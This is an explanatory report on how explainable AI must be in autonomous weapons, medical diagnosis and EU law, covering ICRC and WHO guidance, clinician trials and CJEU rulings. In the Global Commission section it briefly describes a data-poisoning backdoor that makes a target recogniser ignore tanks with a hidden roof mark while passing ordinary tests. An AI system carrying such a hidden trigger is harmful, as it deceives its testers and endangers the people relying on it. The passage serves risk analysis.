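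The metrics are a harder problem. If predictability depends on the user and the surroundings, a single grade for a weapon would be misleading, and a useful grade would have to specify who is using it and where. Spazian and colleagues called such metrics an open technical challenge and wrote that existing test methods needed a significant overhaul. Explanation tools can help testers find flaws, but experiments have shown that explanations can be unstable and conflict with each other, so a heat map alone is not sufficient grounds for approving a weapon.

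### A target recogniser moves from desert to farmland

In a hypothetical case, an army's drone searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks the ones it recognises. Tests in the desert used equal numbers of armoured and civilian vehicles. The drone recognised 98% of the armoured vehicles and mistook 2% of the civilian ones for armoured, so 98% of the vehicles it selected were armoured.

A commander now wants to use it over farmland, where only one vehicle in twenty is armoured. If the drone's error rates stay exactly the same, the share of genuine targets among the vehicles it selects becomes

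$$\frac{0.05\times0.98}{0.05\times0.98+0.95\times0.02}\approx72\%$$

More than a quarter of the drone's attacks would hit civilian vehicles, even though it works as well as it did in the desert. If the new terrain raised its false alarm rate from 2% to 5%, about half of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles.

Before the launch, the commander therefore needs to know what mix of vehicles the testers used, as well as the overall accuracy. It also helps to know which cues the network uses to recognise armour. If one of them is the dust that a heavy vehicle throws up, the weapon could hit a tractor on a dry track. The legal review of a weapon should look for this kind of problem. According to Spazian and colleagues, reviewers have to compare the training and test environments with those where the weapon is meant to be used, identify what could make the system fail, and model the effects of failure.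 The commander is unlikely to do this work but needs the result in a usable form, such as a warning that the weapon was not tested near farm machinery.

During the operation, the commander needs to know whether conditions still match those in the review, and whether anyone can stop an attack. An operator with a few seconds to act can't study a heat map, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that a persuasive explanation could make the operator more likely to accept a wrong target. A warning that the drone is operating outside the conditions it was tested in would probably be more useful. This resembles the "knowledge limits" principle of Phillips and colleagues at NIST.

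If the drone destroys a tractor, investigators have to find out why it behaved as it did and why the attack had the effects it had. They also have to judge whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects, took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm, and followed the law and the rules of engagement. For this they need traceability, which means a record of the images, the scores, the limits the commander set, and the software version that was running. If the network kept learning in the field, the version that attacked the tractor may no longer exist unless somebody saved a copy.

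The commander might reply that no test had revealed a problem with tractors. UNIDIR's researchers take this defence seriously, because it is hard to blame anyone for not preparing for a failure that a careful review gave no specific reason to expect. But autonomous weapons are known to fail in some way. When UNIDIR released *Known Unknowns*, a later study of data problems, Holland Michel called their failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". In the farmland case the defence is weak, because the change of terrain was obvious even if the particular mistake wasn't. It is stronger in an example Holland Michel gives in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, where a weapon meant to attack only other machines collects incomplete data about a building and ends up targeting people.

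### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of armed conflict, and states take its interpretation of that law seriously but are not bound by it. Since 2021 it has asked states to adopt a treaty that would, among other things, ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

International humanitarian law already prohibits any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that people cannot direct a weapon at a specific objective if they cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, so using it is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC concludes that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, whether it is opaque to the lawyers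 who review it, the soldiers who use it, or both.

A second argument applies even to weapons that pass this test. An autonomous weapon chooses its targets after activation, so the ICRC holds that the commander must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This might be possible for two hours on a stretch of road that civilians have left, but it would be hopeless over farmland at harvest time. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on targets, places and duration.

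The ICRC is especially doubtful about complex swarms and weapons that learn during an attack. The makers of these weapons could give only probabilities for their effects, based on the conditions the makers expect. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis, and thinks such weapons would likely be unlawful under existing law.

The ICRC's main recommendation would ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict *and* explain, so a weapon that fails on any one of the three would be illegal. The executive summary of the 2026 paper has "or" instead of "and", which a government could read as banning only weapons that fail on all three. A recogniser with a long record of predictable behaviour that nobody can explain would be illegal under the main recommendation but might be legal under that reading of the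 summary.

### The case for relying on tests and experience

Some writers think such demands overrate explanation. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, notes that the ICRC and the US Department of Defense have called for explainable military AI. He accepts that explainability is a virtue in design, but argues that it mainly helps the people who build and repair a system, while the soldiers who deploy it benefit more from learning to work with it. They may even expect fewer mistakes from a weapon because they have been told it is explainable.

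The Royal Society took a similar view of black boxes in some civilian uses. People's reasoning is also hard to inspect, as the title of Kovite's *I, Black Box* (2019) suggests. Armies have long had to trust soldiers based on their training and past conduct.

Another point in UNIDIR's research supports this view. Requiring users to understand and anticipate what an autonomous weapon will do may give them more responsibility than they have for conventional weapons. The ICRC would answer that they should have more, because a soldier who fires a conventional weapon normally chooses the target, time and place.

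Test results alone don't settle whether to trust a weapon. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, when it depends on the context and the user. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a manufacturer who quotes a reliability figure of 98%. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* raises the practical question of whether a commander may use a system that its reviewers trust only partly. If no weapon is perfectly reliable, someone has to decide how much trust is enough for each mission.

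The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* distinguishes reliability, which measures how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A drone that makes very few mistakes is reliable, but if nearly all of those mistakes involve tractors, it is still unsuitable for use over a farm.

Testers could discover this without explaining the network, but only if they thought to include tractors. Knowing what the network relies on helps them decide what to test. Wood's argument is therefore convincing about the operator, who has little use for a technical explanation in the middle of an attack, but less so about the reviewers, who have to judge whether results from one place will hold in another.

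### The Global Commission's report

In 2023 the Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), with members from AI research, law, ethics and military strategy. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), gives the members' independent judgement and does not bind any state. It covers many military uses of AI besides weapons, including software that armies use for recruitment and planning.

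The commission lists opacity among six common limitations of machine learning and lists unpredictable outputs separately, much as Holland Michel had separated understandability from predictability. It adds that an opaque model can hide sabotage, a particular concern in war. An enemy who tampered with the training data might train a recogniser to ignore any tank with a certain mark on its roof. The system would then perform normally in every test that didn't include the mark, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on test results alone.

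The commission uses an engineering framework that sets out what people in different roles need to understand about a military AI system. Political leaders and top commanders should know how its operating limits differ from those of other systems and how it could fail. Commanders running an operation need to monitor how well it is performing, including whether the data it receives has drifted from what it was built for. Units in the field need to know in detail its limitations, how it can fail and how to reduce the risk. After use, the system is reviewed to decide whether to keep, change or retire it.

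Most of this is knowledge of how well a system works and when it fails. A unit could have all of it without being able to explain why the network picked out a particular vehicle, so in UNIDIR's terms this knowledge is closer to predictability than to understandability. The commission also wants institutions to provide continuous training, and design and testing features that strengthen people's understanding. That seems sensible, since a lieutenant can't be expected to discover a network's weaknesses alone.

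### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. By 2020, according to Spazian and colleagues, the parties saw operators' understanding of a weapon's characteristics as key to using it lawfully and with appropriate judgement. The parties had also noted that states conduct legal reviews of weapons secretly and in different ways, and had asked whether a self-learning weapon would need a new review each time it changed.

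The common vocabulary that Holland Michel wanted has been slow to emerge. *Through a Glass, Darkly* explains that "transparency" in debates on military AI can include explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability.

The campaign group Article 36 wants a legal requirement of "explicability" for autonomous weapons. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that this would rule out some kinds of system, give reviewers a basis for examining new ones, and help courts judge how armies had used those that were allowed. Such a rule would help the investigators of the destroyed tractor if it also required the army to keep the records.

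Neither this proposal nor the ICRC's ban has become law. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They accepted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) names Russia. The talks will continue until 2028, and because they require consensus, a single state can block any requirement to explain these weapons.

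## Explaining medical AI, 2021 to 2026

Reviewers of autonomous weapons disagree about how far good test results can make up for a missing explanation. Doctors have long faced a similar problem, because they often prescribe drugs that have done well in clinical trials before anyone knows how the drugs work. Much of the argument about medical AI is over whether trials are enough for software too.

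Suppose an 82-year-old woman arrives at a hospital struggling to breathe. Her doctor suspects heart failure and wants to give her drugs that remove fluid, but an AI system that reads chest X-rays puts the probability of pneumonia at 85%, which would call for antibiotics. The doctor could ask why the system favours pneumonia, or how often it is right about patients like her. International guidance mostly prioritises the second question.

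### The World Health Organization's principle

In September 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, appointed a group of experts in ethics, technology, law and human rights to study AI in health care. It released their guidance on 28 June 2021, after 18 months of consultation, according to Alzheimer Europe's *WHO launches global report on AI and health* (2021). The guidance doesn't bind governments. ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022) reprints the full text for a joint project of the two agencies.

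The group had 20 members. One of its two chairs, Effy Vayena, co-wrote the survey of 84 AI ethics documents. Officials from the OECD, UNESCO and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed, and speakers from Google and Tencent presented.

One of the group's six principles is to "ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility". Transparency and explainability are ways of achieving intelligibility. For transparency, developers should document a system's assumptions, limits and data before anyone uses it. For explainability, the group borrowed the EU experts' qualification, "to the extent possible", and added that explanations should suit the capacity of the person receiving them.

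The principle mentions only a "possible trade-off" between explainability and accuracy, but in the chapter on regulation the group argued that putting transparency first when the two conflict may not be possible or even desirable in medicine. A doctor can often explain why a treatment is the best option without knowing how it works. The group wanted the same kind of explanation for AI, based on evidence that a system is more accurate than the alternatives. This evidence should come from randomised trials on new patients, since a good score on an old dataset is a weaker guide to what happens in a hospital.

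The group also thought explanations could do harm. A model learns associations that may not be causal, and a doctor who sees them might start using the system for an untested purpose. For example, if an explanation showed that the X-ray system had used the size of the heart, a doctor might begin using the system to monitor heart disease.

Alex John London, a philosopher in the group, had made much the same argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His examples included aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain.

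The group acknowledged that trials are slow and expensive, and that their results may no longer apply if the algorithm keeps learning. Regulators could instead check products less strictly before they go on sale and monitor them closely afterwards. But monitoring may catch bad advice too late for people who have no doctor to protect them from it.

### What the guidance asks people to do

| Who | Main requests that bear on explanation |
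|---|---|
| Regulators | Require evidence from randomised trials; require disclosure of such things as source code, data and analytical approach, with allowance for trade secrets |
| Health ministries | Decide what information clinicians need to judge an output independently; publish evaluations; let patients refuse AI |
| Developers | Define every setting in which people will use the system; identify the major trade-offs; train users; keep measuring errors after release |
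| Hospitals and clinicians | Interpret the output with human judgement; understand the data and variables well enough to explain the system's principles to patients |

None of the four recommendations to regulators requires an explanation of individual outputs. The guidance also recommends that ministries ensure clinicians can tell patients how a system has been validated. The woman's doctor would tell her how well the system did in tests but would not have to explain why it found pneumonia in her X-ray.

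The document is inconsistent about source code. Its advice to hospitals is that the code "should be fully disclosed", but according to its chapter on regulation, reading the code would take a long time and reveal little compared with measuring performance. The chapter is more convincing, at least for deep networks, where the code mostly sets up the calculation and the weights determine the result.

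The group was firmer about responsibility, saying that hospitals have a duty to answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms made them. A hospital therefore couldn't excuse a wrong diagnosis by saying its software was a black box.

### More testing for models that are harder to explain

The next major document, WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023), came from a working group of regulators, policymakers, academics and companies. It has less authority than the 2021 guidance because WHO states in its web overview that the document is not meant as guidance, a regulatory framework or policy.

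None of its 18 recommendations mentions explainability, but a passage on risk discusses it. When data are limited, simple models such as decision trees often do as well as complex ones or better, and people can read them. This is close to Rudin's position. With large and complicated datasets, deep networks may be more accurate but hard to explain. Where the risk of harm is greater, the working group wants people to discuss whether a complex model is worth using and whether "additional validation measures" can make up for the lack of interpretability.

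That last suggestion would let developers partly replace explanation with testing. The EU expert group had also allowed substitutes for explaining a black box, but these were records, audits and honest communication.

How much testing a system needs depends on its risk class. WHO reproduces a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, which combines the patient's condition with the use of the output:

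| Risk class | What falls in it |
|---|---|
| IV | Treating or diagnosing a critical condition |
| III | Guiding care for a critical condition; treating or diagnosing a serious one |
| II | Informing care for a critical condition; guiding care for a serious one; treating or diagnosing a non-serious one |
| I | Informing care for a serious condition; guiding or informing care for a non-serious one |

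The working group calls randomised trials the "gold standard" and thinks they could be appropriate for the riskiest tools, those in Class IV. For other tools, it would accept a comparison in real use.

The woman's condition is critical, so a system that diagnoses her falls in class IV. If the hospital intends the same output only to inform her doctor, it falls in class II. But a figure of 85% could influence the doctor just as much either way, so the lower class is safe only if doctors treat the output as one piece of information among several.

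In its announcement of the document, WHO warned that companies were deploying AI "sometimes without a full understanding of how they may perform", according to AABB (2023), an association for blood banks and transfusion medicine. That warning is about performance, but explanation is still useful after something goes wrong. A technical report from the joint project, ITU (2023), calls for audits of algorithms to find out how errors and harm to patients occur.

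### Models without a single purpose

On 18 January 2024 WHO issued guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in several types of data, such as text and scans, and produce several types of output. Baker McKenzie's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024) describes them as a fast-growing form of generative AI with uses across health care. Such a range of uses makes them harder to test than a device with a single use.

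A doctor could ask such a model to read the woman's X-ray, suggest a dose and write to her family. According to the guidance, people may use these models in ways that neither the developer nor the company selling the application expected, and the answers may change over time. A trial of the X-ray reading would not show whether the suggested dose was right. The 2023 approach, in which more validation makes up for less interpretability, is therefore much harder to apply.

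The 2024 guidance divides the work among developers, providers who build applications, and deployers such as hospitals. It recommends that governments require developers' models to be predictable and interpretable, among other qualities. It also recommends that regulators require information about code and data, and that independent auditors examine the models after release. The guidance thus brings interpretability back as a recommended requirement, but for the models whose inner workings people find hardest to understand.

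According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, governments should use law and policy to regulate health applications of these models "irrespective of the risk or benefit". Even a low-risk application should therefore meet ethical and human rights standards.

The guidance also warns that people often accept these models' answers uncritically because the answers appear authoritative. It still lists answers with chain-of-thought reasoning as a potential benefit for medical students. A student may learn from such reasoning even if it isn't how the model reached its answer.

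BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) presents the 2021, 2023 and 2024 documents together as WHO's current policy approach. The documents are not entirely consistent. A ministry could cite the 2023 text to justify approving a black box, or the 2024 text to justify refusing a large multimodal model.

### What device regulators want on the label

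In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles. The regulators define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Logic here means how the device reached a result, or the basis for that result.

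The words "when available" mean that a manufacturer can meet the principles without being able to explain an output. It should still tell users what the device is for, how it fits into their work, how well it performs, and where it has known biases or gaps. The regulators also want manufacturers to consider when users need the information, since a warning in a manual is of little use to a doctor during an emergency.

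The IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* followed in January 2025. Its ten principles include testing on data separate from the training data, assessing how well the device and its user perform together, and giving users clear information, but none is dedicated to explainability.

Neither set of principles is law, but manufacturers have a strong reason to follow them because the agencies behind them decide which devices can be sold in their countries. The most useful item for the woman's doctor might be the system's results for patients over 80. If the developers had tested it on very few people of that age, the doctor would have a good reason to trust the original diagnosis.

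### Why a heat map may not justify a diagnosis

The best-known case for relying on validation is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), which argues that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient.

Their main example is a heat map, or saliency map, over a chest X-ray. Suppose the woman's map is brightest over the lower left lung, an area that contains lung tissue, part of the border of the heart and some blood vessels. The map doesn't show whether the model responded to a cloudy patch that suggests pneumonia, to the outline of the heart, or to some texture in the image that no radiologist would use. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the model responded to what a doctor would look for.

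Explanations also usually come with no measure of how likely they are to be wrong in a particular case. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can help developers and auditors study a model's general behaviour, but for decisions about patients they would rely on thorough validation, including tests at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

Validation has a similar weakness, because an average can hide poor results for some patients. Suppose a system is right about 93% of patients under 80 and 63% of those over 80. If one patient in ten is over 80, its overall accuracy is

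$$0.9\times0.93+0.1\times0.63=90\%$$

The 90% figure would badly mislead the woman's doctor. According to ITU's reissue, WHO's expert group had anticipated this and asked for tests broad enough to reveal differences by age, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics. Such tests would fix the problem in this example, but patients differ in so many ways that nobody can test every combination separately.

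### The reply from error detection, consent and liability

The best argument for explaining AI decisions is that explanations can help people detect errors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the model to send such patients home could have killed them.

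The asthma rule would have looked accurate in a test on held-out records. The researchers found it because they could read the model's rules. They decided against a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. A randomised trial could also have exposed the mistake, but possibly only after some patients had died.

Post hoc methods can also help show why a system fails. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. External validation showed that the systems did much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps suggested that they had relied partly on markings at the edges of the images, which would help explain the drop in performance.

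The argument from consent is that patients can't properly agree to treatment without understanding why a doctor recommends it. *Informed consent during clinical care* (2021), a case study in the WHO guidance, advises physicians to be open about a tool's weaknesses, including bias. That advice supports telling the woman that an AI system contributed to the diagnosis and that it is less reliable for people her age. It is weaker support for showing her a heat map, which she would find even harder to interpret than her doctor would.

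If the doctor follows the system and the woman's heart failure gets worse, her lawyers will want to know whether the software, the hospital or the doctor was at fault. The 2021 guidance called for procedures that clearly identify the roles of manufacturers and clinical users in causing harm, which is difficult if nobody can explain the error. But an unreliable explanation would be poor evidence in court. For large multimodal models, WHO's 2024 guidance suggests that governments could avoid these problems by presuming that the system caused the harm, so that the patient has less to prove, or by setting up a fund that pays compensation without finding fault.

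Together, these replies make a strong case for explanations that developers, auditors and investigators can study at length. They make a weaker case that an explanation will help a doctor who has only a few minutes to decide, and experiments are needed to test that.

### A trial with 457 clinicians

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each reviewed written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

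Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, was much more likely to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

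| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered participants' diagnostic accuracy far more than the accurate model raised it. The heat maps should have revealed the biases, because they often marked areas with little relevance to the disease. But showing them recovered only about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About two thirds of the participants had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased in this way, so better training might help.

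For comparison, the researchers described a trustworthy colleague's advice in one case, and accuracy rose by 8.1 points. Clinicians can evidently use good advice, but they found it hard to recognise bad advice from the software.

The participants worked from written cases and couldn't examine the patients or order another test. They also saw only one type of explanation. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model, but weaker evidence about explanations in general.

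### Heat maps compared with radiologists

One reason heat maps help so little may be that they are often imprecise. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven ways of producing them with outlines drawn by radiologists. One of their measures was the overlap between the two areas:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{area marked by both}}{\text{area marked by either}}$$

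If a radiologist outlines 400 pixels and the heat map marks 600, with 200 in common, the overlap is 200/800, or 25%. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same abnormalities to show how closely humans agreed with each other.

All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The best method fell furthest short of the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, where a doctor might most want help.

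A heat map with poor overlap may be unfaithful, or it may correctly show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. The doctor can't tell which, and neither is a good reason to accept the diagnosis.

### Newer trials

Later experiments used explanations closer to the way doctors reason. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda and colleagues built a system that named the features of a mole it classified as suspicious, in dermatologists' own terms, and showed where they were. In a test with 116 clinicians, AI advice improved diagnoses, but adding the explanations brought no significant further improvement. The explanations did increase the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system. In the British credit trial, explanations also raised confidence without improving judgement.

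In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw a local explanation, which marked the important area of the image. Others saw what the researchers called a global explanation, which compared the image with one from an earlier patient with the same diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked area were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw the comparison. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

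The marked area also led physicians to agree with the AI more quickly. This saves time when the AI is right, so the benefit of such an explanation to patients depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. A hospital can learn the error rate only through validation, which supports Ghassemi and colleagues' argument even though explanations helped in this case.

Language models can make wrong advice more persuasive by presenting it in fluent medical prose. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians who had already been trained to use AI a chatbot's recommendations for six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for physicians who saw recommendations without the errors, although both groups were free to ignore the chatbot.

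## From recommendations to legal duties, 2016 to 2026

Hospitals can ignore WHO's advice on explaining AI without breaking any law, but companies in the EU have had a legal duty to explain some decisions since May 2018, when the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) took effect. A company that uses an automated decision to refuse someone must give that person at least some information about how it reached the decision, and regulators can fine it if it doesn't. Lawyers argued for years about how much information the law required, until the EU's highest court largely settled the question in February 2025. Lawmakers have meanwhile added rights to explanation to other laws, though some of these have little practical effect yet.

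### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Exceptions apply, for example when a contract requires such a decision, but the company must then usually let the person reach a human, put their case and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" is in neither article but appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights by itself.

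Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford argued in 2016 that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in December that no such right existed. They pointed out that legislators had removed it from the binding articles while drafting the law. In their view, Article 15 entitled people only to a general account of how a system works. On this reading, a refused loan applicant could learn that the bank's model considers income and debts, but not that debts were the reason for the refusal.

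Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles responded in 2017 that the debate had focused too much on the phrase missing from the binding text. That text entitles people to *meaningful* information, and they argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. For example, a loan applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused them will struggle to contest the refusal.

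Both sides had a reasonable case. The sceptics relied on the drafting history, and Selbst and Powles on the right's purpose. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale separately questioned whether the right would do much good even if it existed. They thought that people harmed by an algorithm mostly want the harm remedied, and that audits might achieve this better than explanations.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

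The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to determine who was making the decision. A lender had refused credit to a consumer based on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The consumer asked SCHUFA to disclose the logic behind the score and to erase data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions, the National Law Review reported.

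In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU rejected this argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender doesn't know how the score works and the agency, which does, doesn't make the decision.

The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. If a loan officer reviewed 200 low scores a year and overruled one, the bank would struggle to argue that the officer was really making the decisions. It would have a much better case if the officer overruled 60. The Court did not set a number, so national courts have to judge how strongly a lender relies on a score.

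### A mobile phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose anything more.

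The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how little the company told CK. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to her refusal. The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that this information was false. The case shows why faithfulness matters in law, since a company could satisfy a right to explanation with a false explanation if nobody could check it.

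An Austrian court issued a final ruling in CK's favour in October 2019. The city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to hand over. The CJEU answered more than five years after the first ruling. Few people would litigate for that long over a phone contract, so most will depend on regulators to enforce this right.

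### What the company has to explain

The CJEU adopted the broader reading of the GDPR, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached in their case. The judges relied mainly on the purpose of the right, much as Selbst and Powles had. They said that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

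The judges also compared the law's official translations. "Meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian, and "important" in Spanish and Polish. They treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be useful and relevant as well as easy to understand.

The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive more, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The CJEU held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

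The loan applicant from the earlier examples shows why. Suppose the applicant lives in the EU, earns €40,000 and owes €15,000, and the bank uses this fairly simple model, with both amounts in thousands:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.447-0.0344\times\text{income}+0.1032\times\text{debt}}}$$

These figures give a score of 0.35, below the bank's cut-off of 0.50. The formula describes the model completely, but most applicants couldn't work out from it why they were rejected. It would help them more to be told, "If you had owed €9,000 instead of €15,000, we would have accepted your application." The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation of this kind.

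The formula is still useful because anyone competent could use it to check in a minute that a debt of €9,000 brings the score to 0.50. The Austrian expert wanted CK to be able to check her score in this way, and had also proposed giving her a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. A plain sentence is easier to understand but harder to verify, so a person who gets only the sentence has to trust the company or ask someone else to check.

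The ruling doesn't stop a company from choosing the most convenient of several true sentences, which is the risk that Bordt and colleagues identified.

### Trade secrets

As a rule, Austrian law excluded access to information when disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see.

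CK might therefore never see the whole calculation, but the company can no longer decide that alone. The arrangement also lets an official compare what the company told the customer with what its software did. For a model as simple as the one above, the official can read the formula. For a deep network, the official would have to run altered applications through the model, which requires access to the system and staff who know how to test it.

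### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead regulates AI systems according to risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging people's creditworthiness, deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, and recruiting staff. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer.

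Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. These duties help a bank question the supplier of its lending system, but they give a loan applicant no right to ask for anything.

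Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine. The Joint Research Centre's trial with recruiters and bankers gives reason to doubt how well this will work.

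The right that applicants can use themselves is in *Article 86*. Someone affected by a decision that a deployer took on the basis of output from a system in Annex III can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. There are three main exceptions:

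- systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the water supply;
- cases where EU law, or national law that complies with it, restricts the right;
- cases where another EU law already provides the same right.

An advantage of Article 86 of the EU AI Act over the GDPR is that the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. A loan applicant can use it even if a loan officer made up their own mind after reading the score.

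According to Nannini and colleagues, a European Parliament committee proposed a right to explanation in 2022 that would have covered the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. The text that member states' representatives presented that November left it out and weakened other passages on explanation. The final Act restored a right to explanation, but its wording mentions neither parameters nor input data. A bank could argue that "our system rated your application as high-risk, and we refused it for that reason" covers both the system's role and the main element of the decision. That seems a poor reading of "meaningful", especially after the CK ruling, but the CJEU has not yet ruled on Article 86.

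### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026, shortly before most of the Act was due to apply, the EU amended it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national enforcement authorities not being ready on time.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Who benefits directly | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
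| Article 14, human oversight | Provider | People who oversee the system | The same two dates |
| Article 86, right to explanation | Deployer | Person affected | 2 August 2026 |

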